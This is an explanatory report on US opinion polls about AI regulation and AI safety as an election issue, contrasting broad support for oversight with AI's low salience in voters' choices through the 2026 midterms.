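# Polls on AI safety as an election issue in the United States

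## What a poll must show before an issue can be said to win votes

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of American political polling in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Since then, polls have found that large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favor regulating it. Some advocates and candidates conclude that a politician can gain votes by campaigning on the issue. They can cite the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, a January 2024 survey by a think tank that favors oversight of AI, in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who would regulate AI to one who would take a hands-off approach. Others doubt that the issue wins votes, because few voters seem to have AI in mind when they think about politics. In September 2026, for example, only about 1% of respondents in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series named computers or technology, the category closest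 to AI, as the country's main problem.

Both numbers can be right. People can sincerely want a rule and never think of it in the voting booth.

### AI safety and other AI issues

AI safety, in the narrow sense, means preventing severe harm from advanced AI, such as an attack with biological weapons that AI helped make, or humans losing control of AI systems. It is one of several AI issues. Residents of many towns oppose data centers, the large computer facilities that run AI, because of electricity bills and water use. Workers fear for their jobs, and parents worry about what chatbots tell their children. A voter may feel strongly about any of these other issues and have no view on AI safety in the narrow sense.

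Poll questions often combine different concerns about AI. In the 2024 survey, the candidate who favored regulation did so because the risks of AI are so large, which a respondent could take to mean anything from unemployment to extinction. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about local data centers separately from advanced AI, but its regulated data center option included both protections against extreme risks and job protections such as worker retraining. Someone who chose that option may have wanted either kind of protection, or may simply have disliked a data center with no rules.

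### From an opinion to a vote

For an issue to win a candidate votes, voters must agree with the candidate's position, care enough about the issue to act on it (political scientists call this salience), and see a difference between the candidates on it. The issue must also win the candidate more votes than it loses among those who disagree.

Meier and Campbell (1979), in *Issue Voting*, set out a stricter list of six conditions for the individual voter and estimated how many people met them in the 1972 presidential campaign. Two of the conditions are that voters perceive the candidates' positions accurately and that they form their view of the issue before choosing a candidate. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, point out that people may instead adopt the position of a candidate they already like, or assume that the candidate shares theirs. A single survey can't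 distinguish between these cases, because opinion and vote match in all of them.

In early 2024, many voters saw no clear difference between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on AI that could guide their vote. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whom they trusted more on the subject, 32% said Biden, 29% said Trump and 36% were not sure.

Whether an issue wins a candidate more votes than it loses depends on how strongly people on each side feel, as well as how many there are. Suppose that in an electorate of 1,000 people, 760 favor regulating AI and 240 oppose it. If 3% of the supporters would switch to a candidate who favors regulation, and 10% of the opponents would switch away, the candidate gains about 23 votes and loses 24, a net loss even though supporters outnumber opponents by about three to one. Supporters who would have backed the candidate anyway add no votes unless the issue gets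 them to the polls.

Background checks for gun buyers are the familiar American example. For years, well over four in five Americans have told pollsters that they want checks on all gun sales. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, a proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The usual explanation is that opponents of gun control were more willing to base their votes on the issue than the much larger number of people who favored the checks. Guns are still rarely people's top concern. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) found that fewer than 0.5% of adults named them as the country's most important problem.

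AI safety resembles gun control mainly in that few supporters would change their vote over it. But gun owners have long been an organized bloc, and no comparable group of ordinary voters obviously exists to defend unregulated AI. A candidate who campaigns on AI safety may therefore lose few votes.

### Issue publics

Political scientists call the people who care enough about one issue to vote on it an "issue public." Philip Converse proposed the idea in 1964, arguing that most citizens know little about most policies, but many care about one or two and pay attention to those. On this view, a candidate would need to move only a few percent who care intensely, not the 76%, if those few lived in the right places and outnumbered the equally intense people on the other side.

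Later research gave the idea some support. Krosnick (1990), in *Government Policy and Citizen Passion*, reported that people who attach great personal importance to a policy think about it often, keep a stable view of it over the years and base their preferences among presidential candidates on it. He also reported that they see the candidates as further apart on the policy than other people do. If so, caring strongly about an issue helps to create the perceived difference between candidates that people need in order to vote on it. He found many small issue publics, and most Americans belonged to very few of them.

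Researchers dispute how far this carries over to actual votes. In *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, Krosnick (1988) acknowledged that earlier studies gave little support to the hypothesis that an issue has more weight in the votes of people who call it important, and set out to test it again with better methods. By Leeper and Robison's count, he found a significant effect in eight of 13 tests, but in only two once he took party and ideology into account.

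Leeper and Robison then ran a larger test using data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, for presidential elections from 1980 to 2008. For each of 48 issue questions, they checked whether the distance between a respondent's position and the candidates' positions predicted the vote better among people who rated the issue as important. It did so to a statistically significant degree for eight questions, when chance alone would produce two or three. For 12 questions the estimate was in the opposite direction, and on average an issue's influence was only about 5% greater among those who rated it as important. In a second study, they showed a national sample pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly assigned parties and positions on five issues, which rules out respondents borrowing their views from a politician they already liked. Again, issues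 did not consistently have more influence on the choices of respondents who rated them as important.

These results do not refute the idea of issue publics, since eight significant cases are more than chance would produce and most of the estimates had the expected sign. An issue's effect is also hard to detect in presidential elections, because party loyalty decides most votes. It might matter more in a primary, where the candidates share a party. But the findings do weaken one common kind of evidence, because a respondent who tells a pollster that AI is "very important" has given little indication of how he or she will vote.

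### What each kind of question can show

The simplest poll question is whether people favor or oppose a policy, and the share in favor is the policy's support. Four other question formats appear in the debate over AI and elections. The sample questions in the table are invented.

| Format | Sample question | What the answers show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Which is closer to your view: the government should require safety tests for powerful AI, or companies should decide how to test their own products?" | Which of two policies people prefer | Whether they care, and what they would say to a third option |
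| Open-ended question | "What one issue will matter most to you when you vote for Congress this fall?" | What comes to mind without a prompt | Views on everything that did not come to mind first |
| Candidate-choice question | "Candidate A would require safety tests for powerful AI. Candidate B would not. Which would you vote for?" | Which position is more attractive when nothing else separates the candidates | Whether the preference survives party labels and other issues |
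| Exit poll | "Which of these mattered most to your vote today: the economy, immigration, health care or AI?" | What actual voters give as their reason | Whether the issue changed anyone's vote |

Answers to a forced-choice question depend heavily on the two options offered. The AI Policy Institute tried to make the choice demanding by attaching the strongest objection to each option. In one question, the options were mandatory standards that would have to keep AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, and a policy that left users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. This is a fairer test than asking whether people like safety, but a voter offered only a ban or no rules at all may pick the ban without much wanting it.

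Candidate-choice questions look the most like an election, so they are the easiest to over-interpret. The pollster raises the issue and tells respondents how the candidates differ on it. In a real campaign, candidates have to advertise and compete for attention to get both across to voters. The answers are therefore good evidence of whether respondents agree with a position, but almost no evidence of how important the issue is to them when they vote.

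Open-ended questions err in the other direction, toward understating an issue's influence on votes. Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, and a person can name inflation but vote on something else. Leeper and Robison note that in earlier research, people's judgments of an issue's national importance had little bearing on whether they voted on it. If only 1% name AI, that is therefore strong evidence that AI is not at the front of people's minds, but weaker evidence about the size of its issue public.

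Exit polls have the advantage of large samples. They survey people who have just voted, and most versions include early and mail voters. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) drew on about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. If 1% of them put an issue first, there would be about 800 people to study, compared with about a dozen in a typical Gallup sample. But the issue has to be on the list of answers. The AP survey also asked about the most important issue facing the country, and PBS News reported that about four in ten voters named the economy and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

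### The pollsters and their samples

Pew Research Center, Gallup and YouGov poll on many subjects and do not campaign on AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has a position on AI. Daniel Colson, who had co-founded the fintech company Reserve, launched it in August 2023 with a survey that YouGov conducted. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) reports the results. According to an early mission statement attached to AIPI's 2024 candidate poll, its core mission was "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI" and to press lawmakers to act. The institute would concentrate on catastrophic risks, although much of the public discussion was about jobs.

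The same statement argues that politicians have an incentive to back a slowdown of AI because a strong majority of voters wants one. This assumes that support leads to votes, but the next sentence concedes that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics" because its effects had so far been moderate. Under the conditions for issue voting, that low salience weakens the incentive.

The AI Policy Institute now describes itself as an independent research organization. Colson separately runs the AI Policy Network, which lobbies. This is a reason to read the wording of the institute's polls closely, because an organization with a mission decides what to ask and what to put in the headline. It doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the institute publishes its full questions and results.

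The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and Gallup also find their respondents differently. For its June 2026 survey, AIPI questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels, which are groups of people who have signed up to take surveys. It then gave more weight to underrepresented groups so that the sample matched the electorate on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Respondents who failed attention checks counted for less. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July 2026 by calling random landline and cell phone numbers, and it also weighted its results. Random dialing gives nearly everyone with a phone some chance of selection, although many people do not answer, while a web panel leaves out anyone who hasn't joined it. Weighting can correct for having too few older respondents, but it can't correct the results if those respondents are more at ease with technology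 than other people their age.

The margin of error is the range within which a result would fall in about 95 of 100 repeated random samples. For a result near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(*d* × 0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of respondents and *d* is the design effect, the loss of precision that weighting causes. SSRS's *Americans doubt Trump is paying enough attention* (2026), a poll for CNN, had 1,225 respondents and a design effect of 1.3, which gives ±3.2 percentage points. Gallup's margin was ±4 points and AIPI's ±4.2. Smaller groups have wider margins. For the roughly 340 Republicans in AIPI's sample, the same formula gives about ±7 points.

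Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 76% and 1%. But the margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, so for an opt-in panel the margin is an approximation, and it does not cover errors that come from who joins. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) paid YouGov to repeat some of AIPI's questions word for word, and AIPI reports that the results matched closely. This is useful evidence about the panel, but because both surveys used identical wording, it could not reveal any effect of the wording itself.

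## How much support AI regulation has, and how question wording changes it

In nearly every national poll since 2023, more Americans have favored regulating AI than opposed it. Support ranges from a little over half to almost nine in ten, and much of the difference comes from how pollsters word the question.

### Concern about AI

Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned. By early August 2023 the figure was 52%, and it has barely changed since, even though AI has become far more capable. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The parties hardly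 differed in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned.

Because the question is about daily life, someone who is tired of chatbots may give the same answer as someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI. Asking about the same general mood in different words also changes the results. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, and 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Yet 57% said AI was moving too fast, so some people are evidently hopeful about AI and still want it to slow down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a similar figure, 63%.

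### Demand for regulation

Pew has also asked whether people worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In August 2024, around six in ten worried more about too little regulation, according to BABL AI's *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence's Future, Pew Study Finds*.

A more recent survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, asked a plainer question. In June and July 2026, it asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 68% said too little, 22% about right and 8% too much. This is probably the best single estimate of how many Americans want more regulation of some sort, because the question mentions no danger or benefit and Annenberg recruited its panel by random sampling.

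A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, asked people to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The result is hard to interpret because the question combined safety with data security, and many people who never think about risks such as bioweapons worry about their personal data.

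People can also want AI regulation without trusting the government to do it well. In February 2026, 67% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had not too much confidence, or none, in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. Similarly, 59% doubted that companies would use AI responsibly. A candidate who opposes new rules could appeal to this distrust of government, which most polls on regulation don't measure.

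### Fear of human extinction

Few poll questions focus on AI safety in the narrow sense, but some cover its most extreme case. In YouGov polls, 46% of Americans in April 2023 and 43% in mid-2025 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 56% said they worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

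The share is much lower when the question is about likelihood rather than worry. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, The Argument, an online magazine, found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, about half the share who expressed worry in the UMass poll.

The Center Square's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* reports on a poll that, unusually, asked voters for a policy and a reason together. In the poll, 33% thought AI threatened humanity and that the federal government must regulate it. Another 31% thought AI was no threat to humanity but would eliminate many jobs, and wanted regulation for that reason. About half of the 64% who favored regulation therefore wanted it because of job losses rather than a threat to humanity.

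### The candidate-choice poll

In AIPI's January 2024 poll of 1,021 voters, 76% preferred a candidate who supported AI regulation, and 24% preferred one who favored a hands-off approach. Among Republicans, 71% preferred the candidate who supported regulation. Of all voters polled, 73% also expected AI to become a more important political issue for them, while 27% expected it to become less important.

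Both results add up to 100%, leaving nobody undecided, although the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reported "not sure" answers to its question about Biden and Trump in the same release. On the candidate question, AIPI seems to have either not offered "not sure" or left those answers out of the percentages.

In May 2023, Tech Oversight Project (2023), a group that campaigns for stricter rules for large technology companies, asked whether Congress should act swiftly to regulate AI or whether regulation would stifle innovation. Swift action was the choice of 54%, while 15% feared the effect on innovation and 31% answered "not sure". Excluding those who were not sure, the split is 78% to 22%, almost exactly the same as AIPI's. AIPI's 76% may therefore include many people with no firm view, although regulation would still lead without them.

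AIPI also built a reason into each option. The first candidate supports regulation because the risks are so large, and the second takes a hands-off approach because the potential economic benefits are so significant. This is fair to both sides, but voters who oppose regulation because they distrust the government or fear that China will get ahead have no candidate who shares their reason.

How a question presents competition with China can reverse the result. ITIF (2024), a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, reported in May that 43% of Americans preferred to stay at the technological frontier, while 35% preferred to develop AI responsibly even if that let countries like China take the lead. A month later, AIPI offered a choice between moving as fast as possible to be first and a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and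 foreign adversaries. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. AIPI's question presented caution as a way to protect the country, whereas ITIF's presented it as a risk to the U.S. lead.

### Eight wordings in one survey

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute tested how much wording mattered by asking about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions and results.

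| Question | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative | Not sure | Democrats for oversight | Republicans for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | 82% | 77% |
| A bill to require safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | 72% | 72% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | 74% | 62% |
| Review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | 76% | 64% |
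| A formal review process under an executive order | 65% | 19% | 15% | 64% | 66% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | 67% | 61% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% | 56% | 65% |

Support for AI oversight varied by 19 points depending on how the question was worded, but oversight led by at least 36 points in every version. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that wording affects the size of the majority.

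The 78% result, which AIPI puts first, comes from the most one-sided of the eight questions. The option for standards mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but no drawbacks. The option for no regulation mentions no benefits, not even faster innovation. AIPI included critics' warnings about slower innovation or too much government control in the three questions about a single proposal, and support for those proposals was between 59% and 71%.

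AIPI wrote all eight questions, so the range shows how much support varied across the arguments AIPI chose. None included ITIF's warning that caution might give China the lead. AIPI came closest in a separate question about international safety standards, which included the argument that adversaries like China might continue without restrictions. Support on that question was 55% overall and 49% among Republicans.

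The order of the questions may also have raised support for standards. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had already considered three statements about controlling AI before they chose between standards and no regulation. In one, 84% agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. In another, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. These statements come closer to AI safety in the narrow sense than most poll questions do. But survey respondents tend to agree with statements presented without an opposing view, and it is hard to object to an off switch when the statement mentions no drawbacks.

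Changing the alternative made the largest difference in the questions about bans. When the choice was between a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

Answers about local data centers followed a similar pattern. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to ban new ones from their community. When the alternative was a data center with safeguards, 38% preferred the ban and 47% accepted the data center. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters mainly object to data centers without rules. The answers fit that conclusion, but opposition has grown for reasons that may have little to do with AI safety. Annenberg found that opposition to data centers in people's own area rose from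 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July 2026, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than three points, which is within sampling error.

### Results from other pollsters

Pollsters that don't campaign on AI also find large majorities. In a May 2026 Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest, while 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). In the same survey, 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the survey, using a random sample from a national voter file. But "the public interest" is an attractive phrase that covers almost any concern. Slightly more voters also assigned a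 great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).

Outside pollsters' results contradict AIPI's claim that partisan differences are negligible. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. In the UMass poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, although Eichen and colleagues found no significant effect of party after controlling for other characteristics. The gap in Annenberg's results may partly reflect loyalty to a Republican administration, because the question asks people to judge the government's record. There is a hint of the same effect in AIPI's results. Of the eight questions on oversight, Democrats gave the least support to national security testing, which the question described as something the federal government was already doing. Support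 could become more partisan once voters associate a policy with a president.

The survey results for young people also conflict. In AIPI's survey, concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older, and Fox News found young people less eager for regulation. Annenberg's youngest respondents, aged 18 to 29, were more likely than the oldest to expect AI to harm the country (47% to 30%), and 74% of them wanted more regulation. The questions and samples differ, but AIPI's use of opt-in web panels can't explain the Fox result.

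Another check is to inform people before they answer, as the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation does. Its respondents read a short briefing, weigh arguments for and against, and then make a recommendation (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). In its 2026 survey, 74% nationally, including 73% of Republicans, would allow the government to audit AI programs already in use (Program for Public Consultation, 2026). Support does not fall sharply when people hear opposing arguments, at least in a calm survey. It can be higher in polls without this procedure. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of adults backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

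Experiments that make people weigh several features at once find a smaller preference for safety. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all countries, putting safety first raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points. If the features varied independently, that implies safety would win direct comparisons by about 62% to 38%. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, but it was probably well short of the four-to-one margin in the Fox News poll. This may be partly because every proposal involved regulation, so choosing innovation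 did not mean going without rules.

### The polls of October 2026

Just before the midterm elections, Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) on a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A much larger share, 82%, agreed with AIPI's statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, a condition that even many supporters of superintelligence could accept.

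From October 19 to 22, Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio, two states with competitive Senate races. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that 67% in each state wanted the country to pass reasonable AI safety measures even if it was not always first in the global AI race. About a quarter preferred innovation with fewer rules. Republicans also favored the safety measures, but by only 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. Inquire's memo does not disclose who paid for the poll.

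The word "reasonable" makes the safety option more appealing, and "not always first" sounds much milder than letting China take the lead. Inquire also tested ten specific measures, each of which had at least 73% support in both states. Government safety testing before deployment got 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio, but parental controls and keeping dangerous AI from enemies got more. A politician who cites the overall result as support for AI safety is partly citing support for protecting children. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, smaller majorities favored government audits, 70% in Iowa and 67% in Ohio.

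Inquire's memo claims that candidates who champion safety measures "stand to benefit." More than seven in ten voters said they would be more likely to support such a Senate candidate, but the question did not measure how many of them would have supported that candidate anyway.

### Criticism of advocacy polls

Critics of advocacy polls object that the sponsor chooses both the arguments and the headline. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is open to both objections. In a heading in its June 2026 report, AIPI claimed that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but Republican support was between 61% and 64% in four of the eight wordings. In a June 2024 release, AIPI described a question as forcing voters to choose among four approaches, yet reported 80% for mandatory safety measures and 24% for self-regulation. Those two figures total 104%, so respondents probably rated each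 approach separately. These are faults of presentation, and readers can find the first because AIPI publishes its full results.

The sharpest dispute over poll wording concerned California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of large AI models to take safety precautions and exposed them to legal action if they didn't. In July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in favor and 20% opposed. In August, a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favor and 46% opposed.

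The Chamber's question, printed in full in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), explains most of the reversal. The Chamber told voters that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats," and that companies might leave California. The question included no argument for the bill and did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a manipulative push poll question, one designed to push people toward an answer. The American Prospect, which reported his reaction, also described AIPI as "a pro-regulation polling shop."

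AIPI says that it orders its questions neutrally and frames them evenly. It made a stronger reply that September by writing a new poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was skeptical of AI regulation. Their question gave the opponents' case first, including the risk that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This result is much harder to dismiss than AIPI's earlier ones because an opponent helped choose the arguments.

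The joint poll also suggests that support might shrink during a campaign, as voters learn each side's arguments and backers. Supporters led by 37 points on the first question. When the pollsters presented further arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they named prominent people and organizations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%, a 15-point lead. These were different questions from the first, so the decline is not a clean measure of persuasion.

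## How much AI matters to voters when they choose

Most Americans want AI regulated, but very few mention AI when pollsters ask what matters most. In July 2026, under 0.5% of adults told Gallup that computers or technology were the country's most important problem. In an exit poll four months later, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

### Eight polls from 2026

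The table below compares eight polls. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew Research Center's July survey. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) covers competitive congressional districts. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives the result of an October NBC poll. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, on its post-election survey. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects results from the exit polls and from a TrueDot.ai survey that OpenAI paid for.

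| Poll | Format | Sample and date | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Open-ended: the country's most important problem | 1,200 adults, July 1–19 | Under 0.5% (computers or technology) | Government or poor leadership, 28% |
| Pew Research Center | Open-ended: the one issue candidates should talk about | 1,793 adults, July 6–12 | 2% (technology or AI) | The economy, 27% |
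| Navigator Research | Pick one: top priority for Congress | 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts, May 5–14 | 1% (AI) | Government corruption, 15% |
| NBC | Pick one: most important issue facing the country | Voters, October | 3% (AI data centers) | Cost of living came first |
| TrueDot.ai | Pick one: most important issue in their vote | 1,952 registered voters, October 29 | 3% (data centers) | 14th of 15 issues |
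| Cygnal | What drove their vote | Voters, after the election | 1% (AI) | Last on the list |
| AP Voter Poll | Rate each issue | About 80,000 voters, November | About 25% "crucial" (AI data centers) | Cost of living, about half |
| NBC exit poll | Rate each issue | Voters, November | 56% "crucial" or "major" (AI and data centers) | Government corruption, 90% |

Gallup's result is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to campaign on AI, because Gallup lets people name more than one problem. The July answers add up to 133%, so respondents could have named AI alongside another problem, such as the government, but fewer than six of the 1,200 did. Some worries about AI may be counted in other categories, since a person who blames a data center for a high electricity bill might answer "inflation." But the computers and technology category never rose above 1% between January and July.

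In Pew's poll, AI's 2% matched the figure for crime and exceeded those for education and the environment, which each got 1%. Only 1% of Navigator's respondents chose housing as the top priority for Congress, in a year when the cost of living dominated politics. Candidates campaign on crime, education, the environment and housing, so a low ranking doesn't prove that an issue has no effect on votes.

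None of the eight polls asked about AI safety in the narrow sense. Four asked about data centers, including the two with the highest results. Lundry describes the item in the NBC exit poll as "AI and data centers," while Reason calls it "AI data centers." Under either wording, a voter angry only about noise or power bills could call the issue crucial.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This is probably the same result as NBC's rather than an independent confirmation of it. The two networks have shared an exit poll in past elections through a consortium, the National Election Pool, and in 2026 both found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community.

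### Why 1% and 56% can both be true

An experiment in Pew's July survey shows how much question format affects the answers. Pew asked respondents which issue they would most like candidates to talk about. A random half answered in their own words, and the other half chose from a list of five issues or wrote in another. Healthcare rose from 4% without the list to 19% with it, immigration from 7% to 14%, and the economy from 27% to 47%. AI was not on the list, and few people wrote anything in.

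Asking people to rate each issue produces even higher numbers. In October, 84% of registered voters told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In July, 27% of adults had named the economy unprompted, but the difference doesn't mean that it had become three times as important.

Voters can give a high rating to as many issues as they like. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter gave a high rating to nearly four of the five issues. A voter who ranked AI and data centers fourth could therefore count toward the 56%, but would not count toward AI in a poll that allowed only one answer.

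The share who called the issue "crucial" is more informative than the combined figure. It was 23% in the NBC exit poll and about 25% in the AP Voter Poll. In the AP poll, roughly half of voters said the same of each of two other issues, the cost of living and corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). An issue that voters call crucial still may not have decided their vote, because they can call several issues crucial when all of them favor the same candidate.

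A TrueDot.ai poll suggests that question wording can also inflate ratings. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI depends on data centers and might welcome a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap credible evidence that wording affected the answers.

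Neither 57% nor 33% is the true share of votes that the issue influenced, because the first wording presupposes some influence and the second makes it easy to say no. Both also depend on people knowing what affected their choice, which Leeper and Robison's results give reason to doubt.

### Whether voters see a difference between the parties

In a July Pew Research Center poll, 23% of adults agreed with the Republican Party on AI policy, 22% agreed with the Democratic Party, and 51% agreed with neither. No more than 33% answered "neither" on any of the other 11 issues. Only 9% agreed strongly with the Republicans on AI, and only 8% with the Democrats.

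The 51% is a rough measure of how many people see no difference between the parties. Pew did not offer "not sure" as an answer, so the group probably includes people who knew nothing about either party's position. It may also include people who saw a clear difference but disliked both parties, and who could still vote for the one they disliked less.

Voters who saw no difference between the parties on AI safety had some reason to think so. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

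By November, voters may have noticed that difference. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that an exit poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. This is compatible with Pew's near tie, because Pew asked all adults about AI policy in general, before most of the campaign. Climate Power also has an interest in showing that opposition to data centers helps Democrats.

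Reason makes the opposite argument about the campaign, suggesting that candidates of both parties turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to advertise. If that is right, an issue can become so popular that it no longer gives any candidate an advantage.

Because neither party has a position on AI safety, voters cannot infer a candidate's views on it from the candidate's party. But a candidate of either party could take up the issue without contradicting what voters already believe about that party.

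### How many votes the issue could move

A simple formula puts the conditions together:

Net votes switched = *N* × *s* × *d* × (*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *N* is the number of voters, *s* is the share who vote on the issue, and *d* is the share of those issue voters who see a difference between the candidates. Among the issue voters who see a difference, *p* is the share on the candidate's side. The share of these supporters who would otherwise have voted for the opponent is *a*, and the share of those on the other side who would otherwise have voted for the candidate is *b*.

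Suppose that 100,000 people vote and 1% of them, or 1,000, choose a candidate based on AI. If half of those see a difference between the candidates on AI, that leaves 500. If 76% of the 500 favor one candidate's position, as in AIPI's candidate-choice poll, 380 vote for that candidate and 120 for the opponent. If half of each group would otherwise have voted the other way, the candidate gains 190 votes and loses 60, a net gain of 130. Each switched vote also takes one away from the other candidate, so the margin moves by 260 votes, or 0.26 percentage points.

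| Share who vote on the issue (*s*) | Net votes switched | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 0.26 points |
| 3% | 390 | 0.78 points |
| 50% | 6,500 | 13 points |

These assumptions are illustrative. Pew's result makes one half a reasonable guess for *d*, but no poll has measured *a* or *b*, and the people who care most about AI may not split 76 to 24 as the public did.

The 13-point result is implausible. It depends on everyone who calls AI a major factor basing their vote on it, although most of them also rated several other issues highly. It would also require 12,500 people, or one voter in eight, to change sides over AI, with 9,500 moving toward the candidate and 3,000 moving away. In Pew's July survey, only 3% of Republican voters and 2% of Democratic voters planned to vote for the other party's candidate for any reason.

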